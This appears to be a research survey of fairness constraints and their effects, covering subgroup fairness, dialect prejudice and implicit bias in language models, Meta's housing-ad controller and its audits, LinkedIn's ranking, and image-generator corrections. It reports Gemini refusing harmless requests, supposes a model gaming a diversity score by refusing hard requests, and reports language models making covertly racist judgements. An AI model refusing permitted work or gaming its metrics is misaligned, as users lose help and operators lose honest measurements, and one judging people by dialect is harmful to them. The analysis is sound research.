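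With d yes-or-no attributes there are at least 2^d combinations, too many to list one by one when d is large. Kearns and colleagues therefore set up a game between two algorithms. An "Auditor" searches for the subgroup that the current classifiers treat most unequally, and a "Learner" retrains with a penalty for every subgroup found so far. For acceptance rates, the constraint is

share of population in subgroup × |overall rate − subgroup's rate| ≤ γ.

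In the table, black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 points below average, so the left side is 0.125.

The formula multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size, so it gives small subgroups little protection. At γ = 0.005, it allows a gap of 5 points for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, and 50 points for one that makes up a hundredth. Some such concession is unavoidable, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the "subgroup" of people it misjudged and so can't treat every conceivable set of people equally.

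The search for the worst-treated subgroup can also fail. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution. In practice their Auditor uses linear regression, which can miss a disparity and make the classifier look fairer than it is.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) then asked, in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, whether the problem arises with real data. They used Agarwal and colleagues' method to equalize false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that a classifier marks as positive) for each attribute separately, then measured the largest disparity their Auditor could find among subgroups.

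| Data set | Effect of equalizing each attribute on subgroup disparity |
|---|---|
| Law school | Fell almost as much as with the subgroup method |
| Communities and crime | Fell, but less than with the subgroup method |
| Adult income | Fell, but less than with the subgroup method |
| Student performance | No clear relationship |

The improvement carried over fully in the law school data and partly in the other two data sets. The small number of protected attributes does not by itself explain the law school result, since the income data had even fewer and still showed a large gap. The constraint did not consistently make subgroups worse off in any of the data sets, which suggests that it was usually too narrow and did not move the problem elsewhere.

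On the data about communities and crime, the subgroup method cut the disparity from 0.026 to below 0.005, with a moderate rise in the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup making up a tenth of the population, the gap would fall from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

To check the Auditor, the researchers also examined 400 subgroups by brute force, using only the shares of white and black residents in each community. At first the classifier was more likely to mislabel mostly white communities as violent. A few rounds later the bias had reversed, and it swung back and forth before fading. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest disparity had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. This result is reassuring about the Auditor's search, but it covers only two attributes. On the income data, the method was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. All these figures come from the training data,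 so they don't measure how well subgroup fairness holds for new people.

### Dialect prejudice and stated attitudes

Language models have no single decision to equalize, so researchers compare what a model says about a group with how it treats the group when nobody names the group. The best-known study is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It covers 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its design remains useful because it compares a model trained with human feedback with one trained without it.

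The researchers gave the models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was like. They used 2,019 tweets paired with translations into the other dialect, and 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. For each adjective on a list from older studies of racial stereotypes, they measured how much more likely a model was to use it for one dialect than for the other. They also asked the models about African Americans directly.

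Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people approve of, which are seldom openly racist, but it sets no explicit limit on the model's average output. To study the effect of this feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives with the strongest associations.

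| Model | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, stupid, loud, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the score for stated stereotypes rose from near zero to 1.05. The score for stereotypes about dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

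Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. The gap did widen, but because stated attitudes improved, and prejudice about dialect did not measurably increase. A narrow intervention therefore explains the result better than displacement does. As a reason, Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback data sets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Training can carry over to similar cases, as it did for the models trained under a stochastic-dominance constraint, but a tweet in dialect doesn't much resemble a question about race.

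The comparison involves only one pair of models, which probably differed in more than human feedback. It also uses only nine prompts per measure, so it could have missed a moderate change in the dialect stereotypes.

The second measure looks sound. Experiments with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not explain the results. The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. No court decides this way, but a company might well use a language model to screen applicants' writing.

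Larger models showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice. They were also better at processing the dialect, so they may have learned more of the associations that surround it in their training text. The pattern resembles displacement by a stronger optimizer, but the comparison doesn't test for that, because nobody held overt prejudice to a limit and then enlarged the model.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

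In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) bring a method from psychology to the same question. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers give it two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, and ask it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

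share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1.

It is 1 if Julia gets every word about weddings and Ben every word about offices, and 0 if the names make no difference.

GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to say which of two people was at fault, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it couldn't tell. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint, reports word test results for eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, from 33,600 prompts. On this test, however, the models showed a statistically significant bias on 19 of the stereotypes. The average score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect.

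A second test measured bias in decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The effect was about half as large, at 0.22 standard deviations. If each reply counts as one yes-or-no outcome, roughly 61% of decisions went against the marginalized group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The models declined to answer about a fifth of the time.

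These results don't show that safety training moved the bias from explicit statements into associations. The study didn't include the same models from before that training, so the associations could have been stronger, weaker or the same beforehand.

The word test is also questionable as a second measure because it forces a choice, and a model that has learned which words people associate with weddings has little else to go on. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, since it might be unable to recognize stereotypes at all. The racial associations were strongest with the words "black" and "dark", weaker with African names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic names. Part of the score may therefore reflect how English uses colour words, since "black" goes naturally with "tragic" and "agony" whether or not race is involved.

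The link between word scores and decisions answers some of this criticism. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word choices could have influenced the decision that followed.

The size of the bias also depended on the question format. GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities every time. Equal treatment in direct questions carried over fairly well to these single decisions, but much less well to choices between two people. Those choices matter more for a company that ranks job applicants against each other.

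The preprint found similar associations in GPT-4o, which was new at the time. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later work by Zhao and others in which explicit and implicit bias often diverged, and methods for reducing explicit bias did not necessarily affect implicit bias. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapts the word test to medicine by asking models to assign words such as "reliable" to either Western or traditional Chinese medicine. A preference there might reflect knowledge of the clinical evidence, even though the same score can indicate prejudice in another setting. Results from GPT-4 and its contemporaries are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026, which have had much more training of every kind.

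### Bypassed or removed

Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback leaves racial stereotypes unaffected "on a deeper level", but their evidence consists of the models' predictions for different texts. Researchers have to look at a model's components to find out what training changed inside it.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in a version of GPT-2. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate reward model. The trained model produced less toxic text, but it still contained the components that promote toxic words. Training had shifted the network's internal activity so that it triggered those components less often. The researchers could restore the toxic behaviour with a simple adjustment.

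This is direct evidence that a model can score better and still be capable of the old behaviour. The training may still have served its purpose if the bypass works for everything users type, but an unusual prompt or further training might undo the bypass. An off-metric test could measure that risk by using prompts unlike those in the training data, or by training the model a little more on harmless text and counting toxic outputs again. The finding covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour, and longer training on more varied data might change the components.

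Similar work could help to explain the word associations. The model may process "black" as a racial term, but its training never covered word lists, in which case developers could add them to the training data. Or it may process "black" in such a list only as a colour, so whatever it learned about treating races equally has no effect. Developers would then have to make the model more sensitive to race, which is the opposite of what it would learn from a rule against mentioning race.

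## Deployed systems as measured by their operators

Meta built its controller for housing ads, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), as part of a lawsuit settlement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act, alleging in part that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users receive housing ads relied on protected characteristics. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, summarizes the settlement, which a court approved six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, and stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the VRS to narrow disparities in who received housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing.

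Meta had already limited how housing advertisers could target their ads, and had begun removing protected characteristics from the data behind ad delivery. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that these steps may not be enough, because groups can differ in what they click on, sometimes as a result of past discrimination. The settlement therefore constrains the audience that sees the ads.

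### Measuring the gap

For each ad, Meta compares two mixes of people. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions, for any product, that people in the targeted audience received over the previous 30 days. Someone who sees ten times as many ads as a neighbour therefore counts ten times as much in the target. Meta calls the distance between the two mixes the variance, which has nothing to do with variance in statistics:

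variance = ½ Σ |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|, summed over the groups.

Suppose women make up 40% of the eligible impressions and men 60%, but the ad's actual impressions are 25% women and 75% men. Each group is off by 15 percentage points, so the variance is 15%, the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to match the eligible mix.

The settlement's targets are based on coverage, the percentage of ads with a variance of at most 10%, or at most 5%. Since variance is never negative, an ad that reaches too many men can't offset one that reaches too many women. In this respect the metric is stricter than the limits on average harm in language models, which allow offsetting.

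The threshold is less strict for small groups. If black users account for 12% of an ad's eligible impressions but only 2% of its actual ones, and every other group gets at least its share, the variance is exactly 10%. The ad still meets the threshold, although black users' share of impressions was a sixth of what it should have been. Coverage also doesn't measure severity, so an ad with a variance of 11% counts the same as one with 60%.

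Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It keeps no record of race but estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes, using census figures and Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are black, and a black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code. For a person with that surname and ZIP code, the odds of being black rather than white are (0.4 × 3) to 0.6, or two to one, a probability of 67%. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability of belonging to it exceeds 50%.

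To stop anyone from working out an individual's race from the totals, Meta adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. If the noise follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation σ is given by

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ)/ε²,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, values chosen here for illustration, σ is about 10. Meta adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions. In a batch of 100, a typical error of 10 in a group's count is 10% of the total. After 100 batches the errors have partly cancelled, and the typical error is about 100 in 10,000 impressions, or 1%. The measured gap for a new ad can therefore easily have the wrong sign.

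### A push of fixed size

The controller's feedback is noisy, and it is also delayed because Meta updates an ad's counts only after a set number of impressions. It is aggregated too, since each update covers a whole batch and doesn't show which users belonged to which group. Timmaraju and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it can handle such feedback.

They trained one controller for gender and another for race. When a housing ad enters an auction, each controller receives a user embedding and the sign of each group's gap. The embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes the user's activity, which Meta computes without using protected characteristics. The sign shows whether the group is above or below its eligible ratio, but not by how much. Each controller then either raises the ad's bid for this user or leaves it unchanged.

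In training, a raised bid scores +1 if the user belongs to an underserved group and −1 if the user belongs to an overserved one, but the controller receives only a noisy total for each batch. If women are underserved and a batch of ten impressions went to seven women and three men, the total before noise is 4. A neural network assigns a value to each user, and training adjusts the network until the values in each batch add up to roughly that batch's total. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of activity go with high totals. The training data came from a simulator that raised bids at random. Timmaraju and colleagues also added a copy of every batch with the signs of the gaps reversed, so that each group was underserved as often as it was overserved.

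This training rewards the controller for guessing group membership from behaviour. Let q be the probability, given the embedding, that a user is a woman. When women are underserved, raising the bid has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the best policy raises it whenever q is above 0.5. The controller then raises bids for men whose activity resembles a typical woman's, but not for women whose activity resembles a typical man's. Lipton and colleagues' hiring classifier similarly favoured long-haired applicants of either sex. Meta's metrics can't detect this, because they count how many women saw an ad but not which women.

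The system combines the two controllers by a simple vote. If they disagree, it does not raise the bid, and in the stronger of the two versions that Meta tested, it lowers the bid. When an ad has reached too few women and too few black users, this rule raises bids for black women but not for black men or white women. The ad could then meet its separate targets for sex and race while still reaching too few black men and white women, a problem that Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. Timmaraju and colleagues report no results for combinations of sex and race, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice.

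The vote determines only the direction of the change, because the size is fixed. To win an auction, an ad needs a multiplier of

(highest total bid − the ad's quality bid)/the ad's advertiser bid.

If the highest total bid is 9 and the housing ad has a quality bid of 1 and an advertiser bid of 4, its advertiser bid must be multiplied by 2 to bring its total to 9. Meta calculated this multiplier for past auctions and chose a value that would have put the housing ad first about 40% of the time. The downward multiplier would have put it last about 85% of the time. Because both multipliers are fixed, an ad gets the same adjustment whether its variance is 1% or 30%, and it often loses the auction even with the upward multiplier. If Meta's ranking models became better at predicting who will respond, bids for different users might spread further apart, and the multipliers would lose some of their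 effect until Meta recalculated them.

A controller that reacts only to the sign of a gap tends to overshoot, but the swings shrink as an ad accumulates impressions. Suppose an ad should reach 50% women and is on target when a batch of 100 impressions goes entirely to women. If the ad had 300 impressions before the batch, women's share jumps to 62.5%. If it had 10,000, the share rises only to 50.5%. As with FairCo, the controller for news rankings, later impressions can make up for an earlier skew. Meta also doesn't have to find the right penalty for a violation, a search that causes much of the instability in constrained training.

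### From simulation to live auctions

Timmaraju and colleagues tested one version of the VRS that only raised bids and another that also lowered them. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, compared with no controller.

| Version | Gender, simulation | Gender, live test | Race, simulation | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84.08% | 53.77% | 50.79% | 30.45% |
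| Raises and lowers bids | 92.25% | 76.36% | 67.68% | 53.95% |

The live test used randomly assigned groups of ads, so the controller almost certainly caused the improvement. But the figures are relative, and Timmaraju and colleagues don't publish the starting level. A 76.36% reduction for gender would leave about 9.5% of ads outside the threshold if 40% had been outside without the controller, or about 2.4% if 10% had been.

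The controller removed a smaller share of failures in live use than in simulation. With both kinds of adjustment, it left 7.75% of the original gender failures in simulation and 23.64% in the live test, about three times the share. For race, it left 32.32% in simulation and 46.05% in the live test. Timmaraju and colleagues give two reasons but did not test how much each contributes. The infrastructure needed to run the system live adds overhead that the simulation lacks, and the simulator reproduces the auction imperfectly. The simulator replays logged auctions with altered bids and works out which ads would have won, so it probably misses later effects, such as a housing ad using up its budget sooner because it wins more often.

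The gap was harder to close for race than for gender in every test. Meta's system uses four race categories, and the total gap across four categories is harder to close than the gap between two. Behaviour on the platform may also reveal race less clearly than gender. Errors in the race estimates could hide a remaining disparity or create an apparent one, and the published results don't separate these possibilities.

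In the live test, the improvement rose sharply over the first few days and then levelled off. Timmaraju and colleagues say results usually take about two weeks to stabilize, which was also the length of the test, so it shows how quickly the system starts working but not whether the effect lasts for months. A level curve for all ads combined can also hide swings in individual ads, if some move outside the threshold while others move within it.

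The version that also lowers bids worked better because an ad that the controller leaves alone can still win auctions for users in an overserved group, and lowering the bid makes that less likely. Part of the improvement can therefore come from showing the ad to fewer people in one group instead of more people in the other, and variance doesn't show how much came from each.

### Targets and compliance reports

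In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed on targets with Meta, which had already built the system and presumably had a good idea of what it could achieve. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same until the end of the settlement. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share within the 10% threshold for sex had to reach 82.6% by the end of April, 87.2% by the end of August and 91.7% by the end of December. For estimated race, the targets were 72.2%, 76.1% and 81.0%. Slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions.

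Meta reported its results every four months, and an outside consultancy, Guidehouse, checked them. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the role, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in October, found that Meta had met every target from May to August of that year. Guidehouse had reached the same conclusion in March about the last four months of 2023 and in June about the first four months of 2024. These results are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

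| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Estimated race, within 10% | Estimated race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final target | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 68.8% |

Coverage held steady for a year and mostly improved, even though the targets had stopped rising. This is good evidence that a controller can keep an aggregate stable in a large commercial system. But in the last period, about one in seven of the larger ads was still outside the 10% threshold for estimated race.

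Guidehouse recalculated all of these percentages and got exactly the same results as Meta. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, because data on individual users was not available. To test the steps before those totals, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, ran them through its own version of the calculation, and had Meta process the same data.

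The noise can make a single ad's figure badly wrong even when the overall figure is accurate. When Meta processed the same impressions from the invented data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%. Across all the ads, the errors largely cancelled out, and coverage for race differed by less than 0.6 percentage points from a calculation without noise.

Noise could in principle help Meta by moving ads from just above a threshold to just below it. Guidehouse concluded that in the latest period the noise more likely had the opposite effect, because more ads were just below each threshold than just above. This bunching isn't strong evidence of manipulation, because the controller aims for a gap of zero and receives no information about the thresholds, and any distribution in which small gaps are more common than large ones would produce a similar pattern.

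The choice of cut-off for the race estimates made more difference. Guidehouse repeated the calculation for the invented ads with a cut-off of 60% instead of 50%. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within the 10% threshold rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, while the share within the 5% threshold fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. Some of the difference may come from the noise, which only Meta's version included. A shift of about two points is comparable to the margin by which Meta met its race targets in late 2023. Guidehouse considers the 50% cut-off reasonable and in line with common practice, and the mixed effect gives no reason to think Meta chose it to improve its figures.

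The checks did find mistakes. Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a daily sample of up to 6,000 users. While investigating the results on the invented data, it discovered that its real samples were often too small. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, only 73.2% of them contained as many users as Meta had requested. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024. In the next report, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also given other labels, such as job or credit. The VRS had still acted on these ads, and Meta met its targets when Guidehouse included them.

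Guidehouse also made worst-case calculations. For May to August 2024, it treated every ad with too small a sample or mismatched impression counts as having failed. Coverage for estimated race among ads with at least 300 impressions fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%, so these problems can't explain Meta's compliance.

Guidehouse did not compare the race estimates with what users say about themselves or test how Meta identifies housing ads. Both were outside its remit, although the settlement requires Meta to report errors in a sample of housing ads. If Meta fails to recognize a housing ad, the controller does not act on it and the statistics leave it out. The agreed metrics count impressions, so ten views by one woman count the same as one view each by ten women. A later external audit, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, found that the VRS reduces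 variance but raises the cost of reaching each person.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public record of whether the court extended it or whether Meta has kept the VRS running for housing ads since then. The public reports seem to have stopped well before that date. In December 2025 the Justice Department still listed only five Guidehouse reports, the last of them on the period to August 2024. At the earlier pace, three more would have been due by then. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) had also not changed since January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its checks without publishing them, but the public evidence that the constraint held covers only part of the settlement's term.

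### Recruiter searches on LinkedIn

LinkedIn faced a simpler control problem when it changed the results of recruiters' candidate searches. A search returns a whole list at once, so LinkedIn can correct the mix of candidates before anyone sees it, without waiting for feedback. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*.

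The target for each search is the gender mix of the candidates who meet its criteria. If a group makes up a share p of them, the first k results must include at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring candidate from the groups still below their maximum.

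Suppose 40% of the qualified candidates are women and the scoring model ranks ten men first. The first two places still go to men, but the first three must include at least one woman (40% of three, rounded down), so the third place goes to a woman. The first five must include exactly two women and the first ten exactly four. With two groups and enough candidates, the list meets these requirements however powerful the scoring model is and however strongly it favours one group, whereas a high enough competing bid can overcome Meta's multiplier. The requirement also applies at every position, so women can't all end up at the bottom of the page.

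Geyik and colleagues measure the result with skew, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. If the target for women is 40% of the first results and they make up only 30%, their skew is ln(0.75), or about −0.29. Skew is better than Meta's variance at showing when a small group is neglected. A group that gets 2% of the places when its target is 12% has a skew of −1.79, a severe shortfall, but the same gap can produce a variance of just 10%.

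In a live test with randomly assigned users, the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results. It had no significant effect on business metrics, such as how many messages recruiters sent and how many of those messages candidates accepted. LinkedIn then released the method to all users of its recruiting product worldwide.

The first result mostly confirms that the software worked, since the algorithm builds representative lists by design. The second shows that the change did LinkedIn little or no harm, but not that women benefited. If recruiters had scrolled past the additional women and contacted the same men as before, the total number of messages would also have stayed the same. Counting messages to women and men separately would have been a more useful off-metric test.

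Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested this next step in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* They used profiles from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for short jobs, and asked online study participants whom they would hire. Different participants saw the candidates in different orders, including one produced by DetGreedy. This let the researchers measure whether a fairer ranking changed who was chosen as well as who was seen.

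Fairer rankings generally increased the selection of underrepresented candidates, but the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. It was weaker for jobs where participants persistently preferred one gender, such as helping someone move house, since a ranking can make employers more likely to notice a candidate but can't remove their reasons for passing that candidate over.

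The participants weren't hiring anyone with their own money, and choosing someone to carry furniture differs from recruiting for a permanent job, so the experiment can't show how much LinkedIn's change affected hiring. It does make it unlikely that the change had no effect, but it also gives good reason to doubt that equal representation in the results led to equal representation among the people hired. LinkedIn succeeded if the constraint was meant to give qualified women a fair chance of being seen, but the published results don't show whether it changed who got the job.

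### Fixed corrections in image generators

Some operators try to change the mix of a system's outputs without measuring it as they go. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published by OpenAI in July 2022, announced a change to DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. When a user asked for a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender, the system would apply a technique to make the results more diverse. OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users soon found evidence that it was adding words to their requests. When some asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, the words "black" or "female" appeared on it.

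OpenAI reported that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The starting level isn't given, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure measures whether users noticed diversity, but the stated aim was for the mix to match the world's population. Like Meta's bid multiplier, the technique worked outside the underlying model, which could still associate firefighters with white men. Those associations could still affect details that the added words didn't cover.

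A fixed correction can work well for one request and badly for another. Suppose a generator shows women in 5% of its images of firefighters and 95% of its images of nurses, and a rule adds the word "woman" to half of all requests that don't mention gender. The share of women among firefighters rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, which is close to equal. Among nurses it rises to 97.5%, further from equal than before. A feedback controller that kept a separate count for each occupation would detect the surplus of women among nurses and correct in the other direction. OpenAI may have used a more careful rule, but any rule that doesn't measure the output depends on its designers correctly guessing the size and direction of each bias.

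In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced images such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

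Feedback alone would not have prevented the first error, because the target was wrong for that request. A controller that measured the racial mix of the soldiers and adjusted it to match a worldwide target would have produced the wrong images more reliably. Meta and LinkedIn largely avoid this mistake because they calculate a separate target for each ad or search from the people who are eligible for it. An image generator has no such list, so its designers have to decide from the wording of a request whether a target should apply and what it should be.

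If Google had judged Gemini only by the diversity of the images it produced, refused requests would not have counted. A model could then improve its score by refusing the requests it handled worst, without getting better at the rest. Raghavan's account doesn't suggest that Gemini became more cautious for this reason, but an operator could detect the problem by reporting the refusal rate alongside the diversity of the images.

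## Independent audits of Meta's ad controller

Earlier published results for the VRS came from Meta or from Guidehouse, which Meta pays. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only the tools available to any advertiser. As far as they know, theirs is the first fully independent test of the VRS on live ads.

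### The same ad with and without the controller

Imana and colleagues took ads for things other than housing and ran two copies of each, one with Meta's housing label and one without. They inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that the label switches the controller on. They didn't use housing ads because Meta requires the label on those and may reject a housing ad that lacks it. Meta doesn't seem to reject other ads that carry the label.

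The auditors used six ads that they expected Meta to deliver unevenly. One was for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. Each ad ran in three pairs to measure race and three to measure gender, for a total of 36 pairs. Every copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The copies received about 1,500 impressions on average and never fewer than 1,100, so all were well above the 300 impressions at which the settlement's targets begin to apply.

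The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and gender. Each list held 30,000 people, with 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta matched the names to accounts. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their media market. For the race tests, the researchers took Black voters only from some of the state's media markets and white voters only from the others, so the location of an impression revealed the viewer's race. The researchers sent the two copies in a pair to different lists so the ads wouldn't bid against each other.

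### The racial mix

The controller did what the settlement required. Racial variance is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible mix. It exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the controller, but with the controller it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

The audit is better evidence than Meta's own figures in one respect, because it used the race listed in voter records, while Meta's controller uses estimates of race. If the VRS had met its targets mainly by reaching people whose race Meta misclassifies, the audit would have found little improvement. It found a large improvement, so that explanation is unlikely, at least for Black and white voters in North Carolina.

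The tests on gender are less informative because there was little to correct. In 15 of the 18 pairs, the variance was below 5% even without the controller.

Imana and colleagues had no access to the target mix, which Meta calculates from past impressions. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads they had run with the controller on, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular because the controlled ads are bound to scatter around their own average, so a controller that consistently aimed at the wrong mix would also have looked accurate.

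A separate check that doesn't depend on the controlled ads makes this less worrying. The voter lists were evenly balanced, but Meta matched a larger share of the white voters than the Black voters to accounts, and a larger share of the women than the men. Based on Meta's reported audience sizes, the matched accounts were about 43% Black and 45% male, very close to the estimated target. The check isn't exact, because it is based on the number of people, while Meta's target is based on the number of impressions they received.

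The use of separate audiences is a more serious weakness. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes running two ads to the same audience at the same time as the only known way to separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from other influences, such as competing bids. The VRS audit couldn't do this, so differences in competition may explain some of the difference within any one pair. They can hardly explain a result as consistent as 18 out of 18, but they matter more for smaller effects.

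The same paper shows that errors in identifying people's race tend to hide skew. If an auditor attributes 10% of each group's impressions to the other group, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two ads looks like 16. Some voters will have moved or been travelling, so the audit may have understated both the original skew and the correction. Errors in Meta's race estimates could likewise make the remaining gap in its compliance reports look smaller than it is.

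Besides switching on the VRS, the housing label may also apply older restrictions. In 2019, after an earlier lawsuit, Facebook introduced a special process for housing, employment and credit ads that limited targeting and was supposed to stop the algorithm from considering race and gender. The news organization ProPublica tested the process with researchers from Northeastern University and the advocacy group Upturn, and still found biased delivery. The VRS audit's results for other labels suggest that these older restrictions account for little of the improvement.

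### Employment and credit ads

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS beyond the settlement, announcing in an October 2023 addition to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the system now covered employment and credit ads in the United States. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad under those labels, with three audiences for each label. The last two columns of the table give the variance for two possible targets, the 42% that the auditors estimated and the 50% that a perfectly balanced audience would imply.

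| Label on the hair-product ad | Impressions to Black users | Variance if the target is 42% | Variance if the target is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% | 10–15% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% | 5–10% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% | 6–7% |

The 2019 process also covered employment and credit ads, yet these ads stayed close to the uncontrolled ones, so the older restrictions can't explain most of the change under the housing label.

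The last column shows how much the result depends on the estimated target. With a target of 50%, the employment and credit ads would have been within the 10% threshold. The match rates make a target near 42% much more plausible. Whatever the target, the same ad for the same kind of audience should end up with roughly the same mix under every label if the controller corrects the mix equally strongly under each. The mixes clearly differed, so the controller did not.

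Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta applies more lenient standards where the law doesn't bind it. That is the most natural reading, but outsiders can't see whether Meta set a looser threshold, used weaker bid adjustments or had some technical problem. The evidence also comes from one ad, and part of it concerns Meta's former credit category. Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025) records that a broader category for financial products and services replaced it in January 2025.

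In France, the Défenseur des Droits, the national rights ombudsman, found that Facebook's system for delivering job ads discriminates by gender. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Meta disputes the decision. In its 2023 announcement, Meta extended the VRS to housing and employment ads in Canada but mentioned no country outside North America.

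### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the copies with the controller reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. The higher cost mostly follows from the smaller reach. If both copies spend their full $20, reaching 902 people instead of 1,000 raises the cost per thousand people from $20 to $22.17, or about 11%.

To see who lost, Imana and colleagues broke down the reach of the hair-product ad by group. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when the controller was on. This is levelling down, and it goes further than the definition requires, since the group that was meant to benefit also lost. In a fifth comparison, one group lost substantially and the other didn't gain a corresponding amount. (The researchers later corrected the figures for men, which did not affect their conclusions.)

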